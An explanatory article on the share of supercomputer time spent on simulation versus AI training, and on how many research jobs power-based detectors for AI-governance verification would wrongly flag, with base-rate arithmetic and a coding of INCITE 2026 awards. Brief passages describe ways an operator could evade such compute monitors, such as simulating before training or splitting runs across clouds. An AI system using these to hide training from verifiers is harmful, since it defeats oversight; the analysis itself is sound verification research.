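# How much supercomputer time goes to simulation rather than AI, and what that means for wrongly flagged research jobs

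## What is being counted: simulation, AI and wrongly flagged jobs

A supercomputer links thousands of computers, called nodes, so that many of them can work on one problem together. For most of their history, these machines ran simulations, which are programs that use equations to compute how a physical system behaves, such as the atmosphere or a protein in water. They now also train AI models, which means using data to adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers). On the largest machines, both kinds of work run on accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do most of the arithmetic.

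Several proposals for governing AI depend on an outsider being able to tell AI workloads from simulation. A government or an international body would set rules for large training runs, and a verifier would check that the owners of big computing clusters follow them. The verifier cannot just take the owner's word, and the owner may not want to open its code and data to inspection, so researchers have turned to physical signals, chiefly the electric power that accelerators draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, argue that a regulator must at least be able to tell how operators use their compute.

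A molecular simulation can look like AI training to a detector that monitors a cluster's power use. The simulation repeatedly computes the forces between several million atoms and moves each atom slightly. If the accelerators pause about once a second while the nodes exchange data and save the atoms' positions, power use at the building's meter rises and falls at that rate for hours. Large-scale training produces a similar pattern, because accelerators draw more power while computing a change to the model than while sharing the result with one another. A detector tuned to that rhythm would flag the simulation, and someone would have to explain the job to the verifier.

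That case is constructed, but detectors of this sort do have the weakness it illustrates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and warn that it detects a schedule typical of training, whatever computation produces it. A non-AI program that loops at a similar pace could set it off. They used simulated power traces, so their results cannot show how often real scientific programs would do this.

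A flag is also only the start of an inquiry. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. The verifier must investigate, but the operator may have a good explanation. The expected number of false flags is therefore roughly the number of needless inquiries that a verifier, a computing centre and its users would have to go through.

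### Why simulation and training share the same chips

An accelerator is fast because it applies one operation to a great many numbers at once. The forces between atoms, the flow of air through the cells of a climate model and the layers of a neural network all break down into work of that kind. The overlap shows in the non-AI examples that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded to test their method. Apart from the idle chip, these are short, single operations, among them Fourier transforms, sparse-matrix products and plain matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication is also most of what a language model does. (The set contains no complete simulation program, which limits how much it can reveal about a chemist's job.)

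The order of operations sets training apart. A training step runs data forward through the model, runs the error backward through it, and then updates the parameters. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward part. A detector has to recognize the whole sequence of a training step, because the individual operations occur in all kinds of programs.

Computing centres have no reason to buy separate machines for simulation and AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes Frontier as a system for modelling, simulation and AI in which every node has one 64-core processor and four AMD accelerators.

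Simulation and AI programs can have similar patterns of power use. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of simulation, AI and mixed programs every one to two milliseconds on AMD accelerators. It then grouped programs that had similar shares of readings at each power level, relative to the chip's rated power. The high-power group included LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, as well as image generation with Stable Diffusion, inference with a LLaMA language model, and one training run of ResNet-50, an image classifier.

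This is only suggestive. LAMMPS and ResNet-50 were the furthest apart of any two programs in that group. The method also ignores the order of the readings, so two programs can match closely and still have quite different rhythms, and a training detector relies mostly on rhythm. Jain and colleagues wanted to manage power and did not test a training detector.

They found that the same program can change group when its input changes, which bears directly on false flags. MILC, which simulates the particles inside atomic nuclei, drew little power on a small problem but moved up to the middle group on a larger one. A verifier who has approved MILC by name has not approved every power trace it can produce, so the unit to count is the individual run.

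### Jobs, node-hours, allocations and delivered hours

A *job* is one submitted program run, with a start, an end and a number of nodes. A *node-hour* is one node, with all its accelerators, in use for one hour, so on Frontier it covers four accelerators. A job that holds 500 nodes for six hours uses 3,000 node-hours. Computing centres award and charge for time in node-hours.

Node-hours measure how long a job occupies the machine, whether or not its accelerators are busy, so they don't measure how much power it uses. Jain and colleagues ran a materials program, LSMS, that uses the accelerator only to invert a matrix and does everything else on the ordinary processor. The accelerator was nearly idle most of the time.

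An *allocation* is the number of node-hours that a centre awards to a project in advance. *Delivered hours* are the node-hours that jobs actually consumed. The two can differ if, for example, a project starts late, its code runs faster than planned, or a student leaves. Allocations are easier to find because centres publish lists of awards with a description of each project. But delivered hours are the better measure here, since a detector can only flag jobs that ran.

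### Base rate, detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

A detector either flags a job or passes it, and the job either trains a model or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Job trains a model | Job trains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | correct flag | false flag |
| **Detector passes it** | missed training | correct pass |

The *base rate* is the share of all monitored work that is real training (the left-hand column). The *detection rate* is the share of real training that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-training work that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flags (the top row) that are correct.

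People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but a low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision. On a machine that only ran simulations, every flag would be false, however good the detector. Precision is higher when training is common in the test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a precision of about 97% for undisguised work, in a collection where 867 of 1,404 runs were training. That figure is unlikely to carry over to a machine where training is rare.

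The base rate also depends on whether it is measured in jobs or node-hours. If a thousand simulation jobs each use one node for an hour, and one training job uses a thousand nodes for an hour, training makes up half of the node-hours but only about 0.1 per cent of the jobs. Counting wrongly flagged jobs requires the share of jobs, but most published records give shares of hours.

The false-positive rate can be misread in a similar way, because it is a rate per window, not per job. Classifiers label each *telemetry window*, a stretch of measurements that lasts five seconds in some studies and five minutes in others. A job that runs all day contains hundreds or thousands of windows, and each is another chance of a false flag.

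A detector's false-positive rate, and so the number of research jobs it wrongly flags, also depends on who sets its threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a job is flagged. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would set a low threshold and accept more false flags. A cloud company would probably set a higher one to avoid flagging paying customers.

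### Four codes for research computing

A growing body of scientific work uses both simulation and AI. A mention of machine learning in a project description may therefore mean any of several things, which a four-way code distinguishes.

| Code | What the hours go to | Example | Counts as AI in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simulation with no learned part | Molecular dynamics with a fixed formula for the forces | neither estimate |
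| B | Simulation whose output will later train a model | Quantum-mechanical calculations that supply examples for a learned force field | high estimate only |
| C | Simulation that runs a trained model inside it | Molecular dynamics that takes its forces from the learned force field | high estimate only |
| D | Mainly training or serving a model | Fitting the force field itself | both estimates |

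(A force field is the rule that gives the force on each atom. A learned one is a neural network that imitates expensive quantum-mechanical calculations at a fraction of the cost.)

One materials group could run jobs under all four codes in a year, so the table follows a single line of work. The low estimate of the AI share counts only D, and the high estimate counts B, C and D. The estimates differ partly because jobs can be classified by what the machine was doing or by what the work was for, and partly because it is unknown how projects divide their time.

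The difference is clearest in code B, which covers simulations that produce data for AI. A funding agency might well report these jobs as AI, but on the chip they are simulations like those in code A, because the later use of the data doesn't affect the current the accelerator draws. A detector that flags one of them has therefore produced a false positive.

Code C jobs run a neural network at every step but train nothing, so flagging them is also a mistake. They may be easier than ordinary simulations to mistake for training. Jain and colleagues found that DeePMD, a program for learned force fields, fell in the same middle power group as a ResNet-50 training run. They put DeePMD and OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, under a combined label for simulation and machine learning. Under the four codes, OpenFold belongs in D because its hours go to running a model, whereas a molecular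 simulation that merely calls a learned force field belongs in C.

Code D includes inference as well as training. A centre that spends its D hours serving a finished model to users isn't training anything, and a training detector should not flag it. The D share is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on the base rate of training than as the base rate itself. Some projects coded B or C also include training, for instance when a group refits its force field halfway through a simulation campaign, but by definition they spend most of their hours on other work.

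### Which training is the detector meant to find?

Everything so far has treated training as the thing sought. Whether that is right depends on the rule that the detector serves.

Rahman and Tajdari ask the question in its broadest form: "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?" By that test, flagging a university group that trains a foundation model for science is a correct detection, even though the group has done nothing wrong. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data such as protein sequences or weather records, that others then adapt.

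Most proposed rules are much narrower. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A rule aimed at undeclared runs on this scale would not apply to the university group. The Frontier supercomputer is an exascale machine, which performs about 10^18 operations a second on a standard benchmark, so 10^26 operations would take the whole machine a little over three years. Training uses less precise arithmetic, which accelerators do faster, so the true time would be shorter, though most likely still months with no other jobs running. A public research centre could hardly overlook such a job, so the base rate of undeclared training on this scale at a machine of this kind must be close to zero.

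The detector cannot simply ignore small runs, because power rhythms reveal little about a run's size. Kimpson and colleagues concede that their method would also flag fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and smaller runs that an agreement permits. Estimating a run's size requires a separate measurement of total energy, which sets only a loose limit when the operator is trying to cheat. A verifier enforcing a frontier-scale rule would probably flag all training first, then sort the flags by size using the number of nodes and the hours, if it can trust those records.

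There is still a decent argument for keeping the broad target, because a developer could split one huge run across several cloud companies so that each piece stays under the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching this depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own chips. However, the broad target also catches every lawful small run.

Kimpson's monitor looks for undeclared work rather than AI training. It compares the signal with recordings of the work the operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything else. An undeclared climate model would rightly trigger it, even though it involves no AI. The relevant base rate is therefore the share of work that is undeclared, which award lists and usage reports do not show.

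Changing what a rule targets changes the error count, even if the detector stays the same. In an invented month of 1,000 jobs, 100 train modest scientific models and 900 are simulations. The detector flags 98 of the training jobs and 27 of the simulations. If the rule covers any training, 98 flags are correct and 27 are false. If it covers only undeclared frontier-scale training, all 125 flags are false, and most of the people facing an inquiry are scientists who really were training a model. The false-positive rate rises from 3% to 12.5% because the lawful training runs now count as jobs that should not be flagged, and the detector flags nearly all of them.

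## From a base rate to an expected number of false flags

Suppose a verifier monitors N jobs in a month. A share p of them train a model, which leaves N × (1 − p) jobs that do not. The detector flags a share d of the training jobs (the detection rate) and a share f of the others (the false-positive rate). Multiplying each group by its own rate gives the expected number of flags:

correct flags = N × p × d

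false flags = N × (1 − p) × f

Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Inference jobs belong with the simulations, in 1 − p.

An invented classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives these results on 10,000 jobs.

| Base rate p | Training jobs | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
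| 10% | 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

As training jobs become rarer, precision falls sharply but the number of false flags barely changes. When almost every job is a non-training job, the count is close to N × f. Uncertainty about how much AI a machine runs therefore has a limited effect on the count, which falls only from 100 to 50 if half the jobs are training rather than none. A tenfold error in f changes the count tenfold.

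The same relation is easier to use as odds, meaning the ratio of correct flags to false ones:

odds that a flag is correct = p/(1 − p) × d/f

The likelihood ratio, d/f, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a training job than any other job. For the invented classifier, it is 99. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that a random job is training are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 99, which makes them roughly 1 to 10.

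Solving for f gives the false-positive rate that a verifier needs to reach a chosen precision P:

f = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

If 10% of jobs are training, a precision of 90% requires a false-positive rate of at most about 1.2%, which the invented classifier meets. If only 0.1% are training, the same precision requires a rate of at most about 0.011%, or one job in 9,000, and the classifier's rate is about ninety times too high. Raising the detection rate, d, cannot close that gap because it is already 99%.

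*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a measured example from the detection of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's flags are correct, compared with only 13% for a combination of several detectors, because the combination's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

This arithmetic is standard in medical screening. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy alone and ignoring how rare its target is.

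Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations that writes a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate and a detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms would still be real. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

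Axelsson also expected the security officer reading the alarms to stop believing them long before the workload became impossible. If ten records count as one event, the site produces 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms daily and a precision near 2%. One officer might get through that many. The evidence for the loss of trust is thinner, because he found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. A treaty inspector with a duty to follow up every flag may behave differently.

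Later authors have kept the same arithmetic and debated how to respond to an alarm that is probably false. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) selects the response with the lowest expected cost. Its example uses a simulated air force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and assumes that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The detector setting with the lowest expected cost catches 72% of intrusions with a false-positive rate of 0.015%. At that setting, only about one alarm in four is real by the precision formula, but responding is still the better choice.

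On this view, an inquiry is worth opening when the odds that the flag is correct exceed the harm of a needless inquiry divided by the harm of a missed run. For the invented classifier at a base rate of 0.1%, missing a run must do at least ten times as much harm as a needless inquiry. Many people would accept that for a secret run at the frontier of AI, but it is much harder to defend for a university group's small model.

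The cost ratio is the weak point, because nobody has a market price for an undeclared training run. Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006), object that people often set such costs subjectively. They propose a measure that doesn't need costs, the fraction of the initial uncertainty about each event that the detector's output removes. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector that misses 10% of intrusions and flags 10% of normal events, the measure is 0.14. Cutting false positives tenfold raises it to 0.31, while cutting misses tenfold raises it only to 0.18. So reducing false positives remains the priority, as Axelsson argued, even without his assumptions about tired operators. But a verifier can't use the measure to decide whether a particular flag deserves an inquiry.

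A verifier could also wait for a second or third flag on the same project before responding, though it would then discover any real violation later. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

Detectors have improved less than these methods for using them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts most false-alarm rates for anomaly-based detection at around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. He calculates that at a rate of 0.37%, a network receiving about 120 million packets an hour (a 2011 figure) would produce some 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alarms an hour, every shift would need almost 37,000 analysts. He concedes that counting whole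 sessions instead of packets makes the problem smaller, which is one reason for a verifier to count jobs.

Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some divide false alarms by all normal events, which gives f, and others divide them by all alarms, which gives one minus the precision. For the invented classifier at a base rate of 0.1%, the first definition gives 1% and the second gives 91%, so anyone who uses a published rate has to check its denominator.

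### Different programs have different false-positive rates

The formulas treat f as a property of the detector, but it also depends on what the detector is watching. If w is the share of the non-training jobs that belongs to one kind of work, and that kind has its own false-positive rate, then

f = sum over all kinds of work of (w × that kind's false-positive rate)

The four codes for research computing suggest a natural grouping. Suppose that 9,000 non-training jobs divide as follows (all rates invented).

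| Kind of work | Jobs | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with no learned part (codes A and B) | 7,200 | 0.5% | 36 |
| Simulation that runs a trained model inside it (code C) | 900 | 4% | 36 |
| Running a finished model (the inference part of code D) | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| All non-training work | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |

Code C makes up a tenth of the jobs but accounts for as many false flags as all the ordinary simulations together. If scientists moved their work until code C made up 30% of these jobs and ordinary simulation 60%, the average false-flag rate would rise to 1.7% and the number of false flags to 153, with the same detector and the same number of jobs.

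*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in tests of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. Precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks were, because three of the detectors flagged some harmless cases far more readily than others. When 2% of cases were attacks, one of those detectors raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. The same algebra applies to flagging climate models. A false-positive rate measured on idle chips and single operations, such as those in Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI set, is an average over a mix of workloads that no computing centre has.

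False flags can also arrive unevenly. Research groups often submit the same program hundreds of times with slightly different inputs, and a detector that misreads one of those runs will probably misread the rest. Suppose the 9,000 jobs consist of 18 campaigns of 500 near-identical runs, and each campaign has a 1% chance of looking like training. The expected number of false flags is still 90 a month, but about 83% of months have none and the others have at least 500. If all 9,000 jobs were independent, the count would nearly always lie between 70 and 110. To plan its staffing, a verifier needs to know how false flags will cluster as well as how many to expect on average.

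But 500 flags from one campaign may need only one inquiry, if the verifier can confirm that the runs are alike. So the number of wrongly flagged jobs is an upper limit on the number of needless inquiries.

### Turning node-hours into jobs

To get from published node-hours to the number of jobs in the false-flag formula, a verifier needs the average size of a job:

false flags = non-training node-hours / average node-hours per non-training job × f

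If a machine delivers a million node-hours in a month, 80% of them go to work other than training, and those jobs average 100 node-hours, it runs 8,000 of them. At f = 1%, that gives 80 false flags. If the jobs average 20 node-hours, there are 40,000 of them and 400 false flags. The size of the training jobs does not affect the count, so a fairly rough estimate of the AI share is enough if there are good records of the other jobs.

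Precision does depend on the size of the training jobs. The odds convert like this:

odds of training by jobs = odds of training by node-hours × (average size of a non-training job / average size of a training job)

The same usage report can be compatible with very different base rates, depending on the size of the jobs. Suppose the report shows that training takes 20% of the node-hours, which is odds of 1 to 4. If training jobs are on average five times as large as the others, the odds by number of jobs are 1 to 20 and the base rate is under 5%. If they are on average a tenth of the size, perhaps because a group tries out hundreds of small models, the odds are 10 to 4 and the base rate is 71%.

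Whether to count jobs or node-hours depends on what happens after a flag. Inquiries are made per job or per project, so the job count measures the paperwork. If the verifier could suspend a flagged job, the loss to science would depend on node-hours, and wrongly suspending one job that uses half the machine could do more harm than wrongly suspending a hundred small ones. Multiplying the non-training node-hours by f estimates that loss only if the detector wrongly flags large and small jobs at the same rate. That is doubtful, since large jobs tend to communicate in different patterns from small ones, and long jobs give the detector more chances to make a mistake.

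Axelsson called this difficulty the "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had avoided it by fixing the unit at ten log records.

### Many verdicts on one job

To turn a false-positive rate per telemetry window into a rate per job, a verifier needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The simplest is to flag a job as soon as any one window looks like training. If the windows are independent and each has a false-positive rate w, a job with n windows escapes only if all n verdicts are correct:

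false-positive rate per job = 1 − (1 − w)^n

With w at 1% and five-minute windows, the result depends heavily on how long the job runs.

| Length of job | Windows | Jobs flagged if windows are independent | Jobs flagged if all windows in a job agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 11% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 72 | 52% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 288 | 94% | 1% |

Under this rule and with independent windows, a detector that correctly clears 99% of harmless windows still flags nearly every simulation that runs for a day. To keep false flags to 1% of day-long jobs, the false-flag rate per window would have to be about 1 in 29,000. Shorter windows lead to more false flags if the rate per window stays the same. An hour contains 720 five-second windows, so a 1% rate per window would flag almost every harmless job that runs for an hour.

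The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which a program either looks like training all the time or never does. Real jobs lie somewhere between. A simulation repeats the same time step for hours, so if one window resembles training, the next probably will too. But saving files or changing the size of the time step can occasionally make a window look different from the rest.

A mixed case is probably more realistic. Suppose 2% of non-training jobs come from programs that trip the detector in 40% of their windows, and the rest trip it in 0.2%. The average over all windows is still 1%. The "any window" rule now flags 4.3% of hour-long jobs, and a little under half of those come from the programs that trip the detector often.

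Requiring more than one flagged window removes most chance errors. StatsDirect's *Screening Test Errors* describes the medical version, in which a patient counts as positive only if at least two of three tests are positive. If a verifier requires three flagged windows out of twelve, and the windows are independent with w at 1%, the share of hour-long jobs flagged drops from 11% to about 0.02%. In the mixed case it drops only from 4.3% to 1.8%. Practically all the remaining false flags come from the troublesome 2%, because a program whose normal behaviour resembles training will resemble it again in the next window.

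The required number of flags also has to grow with the length of the job. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that when a system flags people for matching several attributes, false flags fall very quickly once the required number of matches exceeds the number expected by chance. Too high a requirement, however, also misses real targets. At a false-flag rate of 1% per window, chance alone produces an average of 0.12 flagged windows in an hour and almost three in a day, so a fixed threshold of three would still flag 55% of day-long jobs.

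A test that accumulates evidence avoids this dependence on length. Each verdict multiplies the odds that the job is training by a likelihood ratio, and the verifier acts only when the running product passes a set level. If the invented classifier's rates apply to single windows, a flagged window multiplies the odds by 99 and a passed window divides them by 99. The verifier can therefore keep a score, adding one for each flagged window and subtracting one for each passed window, and flag the job when the score reaches plus two. If the windows are independent, a harmless job has a (1/99)^2 chance, or about 1 in 9,800, of ever being flagged, however long it runs. A job that trains from the start is almost always flagged within minutes.

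This guarantee depends on the rate used to calculate it. A program that trips the detector in more than half of its windows is certain to reach plus two eventually. A cheat could also exploit the way earlier windows keep counting toward the score. A job that simulates for ten hours and then trains for two would start training with a score near minus 120 and finish far below the threshold. Resetting the score to zero whenever it goes negative prevents this, but it removes the fixed limit on false flags, and long jobs are again more likely to be wrongly flagged than short ones.

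Combining two different detectors raises the same question of independence. Ulvila and Gaffney show how to find the lowest-cost response to a pair of detectors, assuming their errors are independent. But two power-based detectors would probably make the same error on a rhythmic simulation.

### Working back from flags to the base rate

A verifier may not know the base rate and may hope to learn it from the detector's own output. The share of jobs flagged is not a good estimate, because it includes the false flags and leaves out the missed training:

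share flagged = pd + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. When the invented classifier flags 1,080 of 10,000 jobs, the correction gives (10.8% − 1%) / 98%, or 10%, which is the true base rate. The uncorrected share of 10.8% is only slightly too high. But at a true base rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags about 1.1% of jobs, eleven times the true share.

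The correction fails there, where it is most needed, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in f can be as large as the base rate being estimated. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1% and the verifier believes f is 1%. If f is really 1.1%, the estimated base rate is 0.2%, twice the true value. If f is really 0.9%, the estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) re-examines a study that tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies early in the pandemic and found 50 positives, or 1.5%. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the study's researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. But the test had also given 2 positives among 401 samples known to be negative, and a slightly higher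 false-positive rate could account for every positive result. Without adjusting for the make-up of the sample, Gelman and Carpenter estimated a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate.

How many known cases would a verifier need? Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. When training is rare, the part due to f dominates, and the standard error from that part is approximately

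√(f(1 − f)/r) / (d − f)

where r is the number of jobs known not to be training on which someone measured f. For the invented classifier and r = 1,000, this is 0.32 percentage points, three times the base rate of 0.1% that the verifier is trying to measure. Bringing it down to 0.05 points would take about 41,000 known jobs. In their own example, Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the study that supplied the false-positive rate had tested only 32 people without HIV.

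Better statistical methods help with part of this. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, ran about a million simulated surveys. The usual confidence intervals contained the true prevalence too rarely, while Bayesian intervals and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel performed as intended. The Bayesian method also rules out negative prevalence estimates. But it cannot supply missing knowledge of f, and what is known about a training detector's f at one centre may not apply at another. Gelman and Carpenter found that error rates for the antibody test varied between studies, even though the test was meant to be the same everywhere. The mix of programs probably varies more between supercomputing centres than the antibody test did between studies.

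A machine that runs almost no AI training can still be used to set an upper limit on f, the false-positive rate. As long as the detector flags training at least as often as other work, the share of jobs flagged cannot be lower than f, apart from sampling error. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to Slovakia's mass testing programme. It treated every positive result as false and took its limit from the county with the lowest upper confidence bound on the share of positives. A verifier could do the same at a centre that runs almost nothing but simulation. If the detector flagged 30 of 10,000 jobs there, the false-positive rate for that mix of programs would be at most about 0.3%, plus a margin for sampling error. The verifier would not need to know which of the 30 jobs were actually training.

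## Award lists for Frontier and Aurora

The US Department of Energy gives outside scientists time on two exascale machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The department and its laboratories publish who receives the time and for what, so the award lists are the easiest place to start estimating how much of that time goes to AI.

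The largest share is awarded through a yearly competition called INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the share as up to 60% of the available node-hours on each machine. A second programme, the Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC, gets between 10% and 30%, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. If both programmes take their maximum, about 10% is left for the directors of the computing centres to award at their discretion. Scientists can request discretionary time at any time of year, often to adapt and test their code before they apply for a large award.

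INCITE is meant for large projects, with expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. Requests below a fifth of the average award may belong in another programme. Panels of scientists rank the proposals, the computing centres check whether the code is ready, and a committee of centre managers makes the final choice. A student who wants to test a few hundred small neural networks is therefore more likely to use discretionary time, which the INCITE list does not cover.

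INCITE encourages proposals that combine simulation with machine learning, so applicants also have a reason to mention AI. A project's title therefore doesn't reliably show how the project uses its computing hours.

### How many projects are in the 2026 list?

On 17 November 2025, INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects for 2026, chosen from 143 proposals. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility has the same announcement on its website, so its figure of 75 is not a separate count.

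INCITE also publishes a file of 75 fact sheets, each for one award, but they don't cover the same 75 projects. The file's bookmarks name 78 awards, three of which, listed under the surnames Gangrade, Collins and Kotmarthi, have no sheet. The Collins award is certainly real, because the November announcement lists it with 210,000 node-hours on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. That makes at least 76 awards on record. The bookmark numbers stop at 77, with one further name unnumbered, which may explain why later reports give 77 projects.

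The official count remains 75, and everything below is based on the 75 fact sheets. The missing awards could matter a little. If the other two were average-sized AI projects on Aurora, they would raise the low estimate of Aurora's AI share from 17% to about 22%.

### The coding rule

No official tally sorts the awards by type of computing, so this one is the reference's own count. Each fact sheet gives a title, the node-hours on each machine and a short summary of the research. The count gives each project one of the four codes, from A for ordinary simulation to D for mainly training or running a model, and assigns all of the project's hours to that code. The rule was:

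- **D** if training or running a model is the main computing work in the summary.
- **C** if a trained model supplies part of a simulation or steers it, or if the summary combines simulation and AI without making clear which one dominates.
- **B** if simulation is the main computing work and one aim of the project is to train a model on the results, or to supply data for that purpose.
- **A** for everything else, including projects that mention machine learning only in passing or as a possible later use of their data.

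When a project could be coded either C or D, the rule is to code it C, which avoids inflating the low estimate. Someone else applying the rule would probably code several projects differently, so every project coded B, C or D is listed below, with awards in thousands of node-hours.

| Project (principal investigator) | Code | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, a language model for science (Stevens) | D | – | 3,000 | 75 |
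| Foundation models for materials (Viswanathan) | D | – | 1,000 | – |
| Language model for biological networks (Jacobson) | D | 750 | – | – |
| Language models for medical records (Crivelli) | D | 700 | 100 | – |
| Deep learning for protein interactions in disease (Kozakov) | D | 700 | – | – |
| Foundation model for turbulence (Zhang) | D | 650 | – | – |
| Protein design from text prompts (Ranganathan) | D | – | 550 | 90 |
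| Foundation model for plant images (Tsaris) | D | 520 | – | – |
| Genome language model (Wells) | D | – | 400 | – |
| Geothermal systems (Trebotich) | C | 1,000 | – | – |
| Temperature and density in fusion plasma (Hager) | C | – | 1,000 | 250 |
| Light and matter in quantum materials (Nakano) | C | – | 1,000 | – |
| Drugs for disordered proteins (Ramanathan) | C | – | 800 | 50 |
| Phase diagrams of alloys (Freitas) | C | 545 | – | – |
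| Digital twins of the human body (Coveney) | C | – | 500 | – |
| Catalysts and batteries (Kozinsky) | C | 400 | 430 | 150 |
| Covalent drug discovery (Barca) | C | 396 | – | – |
| Riboswitch inhibitors (Piquemal) | B | – | 1,300 | – |
| Chemical reaction rates (Elliott) | B | – | 1,200 | – |
| Energetic particles in fusion plasma (Wei) | B | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Organic semiconductors (Marom) | B | – | 1,000 | – |
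| Quantum Monte Carlo data for materials (Wagner) | B | – | 950 | – |
| Turbulence in stellarators (Churchill) | B | 600 | – | – |
| Changing catalyst surfaces (Alexandrova) | B | – | 150 | – |

The other 51 projects are coded A.

### The tally

The next table gives node-hours for each machine, with the number of awards in brackets. A project with time on two machines counts once in each column.

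| Code | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,338,737 (40) | 14,958,000 (20) | 1,834,000 (10) |
| B | 1,600,000 (2) | 5,600,000 (6) | 0 |
| C | 2,340,468 (4) | 3,730,000 (5) | 450,000 (3) |
| D | 3,320,000 (5) | 5,050,000 (5) | 165,000 (2) |
| Total | 37,599,205 (51) | 29,338,000 (36) | 2,449,000 (15) |
| **Low AI share (D)** | **8.8%** | **17.2%** | **6.7%** |
| **High AI share (B, C and D)** | **19.3%** | **49.0%** | **25.1%** |

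The columns should not be added together, because a node-hour is a different amount of computing on each machine. A Frontier node has four AMD accelerators, while an Aurora node has six from Intel. Frontier's peak speed is 2 exaflops, about 45 times Polaris's 44 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), but its INCITE total is only about 15 times as large. If INCITE hands out a similar share of both machines, one Frontier node-hour equals roughly three on Polaris in peak arithmetic. INCITE adds the machines together when it reports that applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours. This works for showing demand but would distort an estimate of AI's share of computing.

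By either estimate, most of the INCITE time on Frontier goes to simulation with no learned part. Lattice QCD, a branch of particle physics, has 3.75 million node-hours there, more than all five projects coded D combined.

Aurora looks quite different from Frontier, but much of its low estimate of AI's share comes from one project, AuroraGPT. That project has 3 million node-hours, the largest award on either exascale machine and 10% of all INCITE time on Aurora. Without it, Aurora's low estimate would be 7.8%, slightly below Frontier's. The high estimate depends much less on a single award, because eleven Aurora projects combine simulation and AI under codes B and C.

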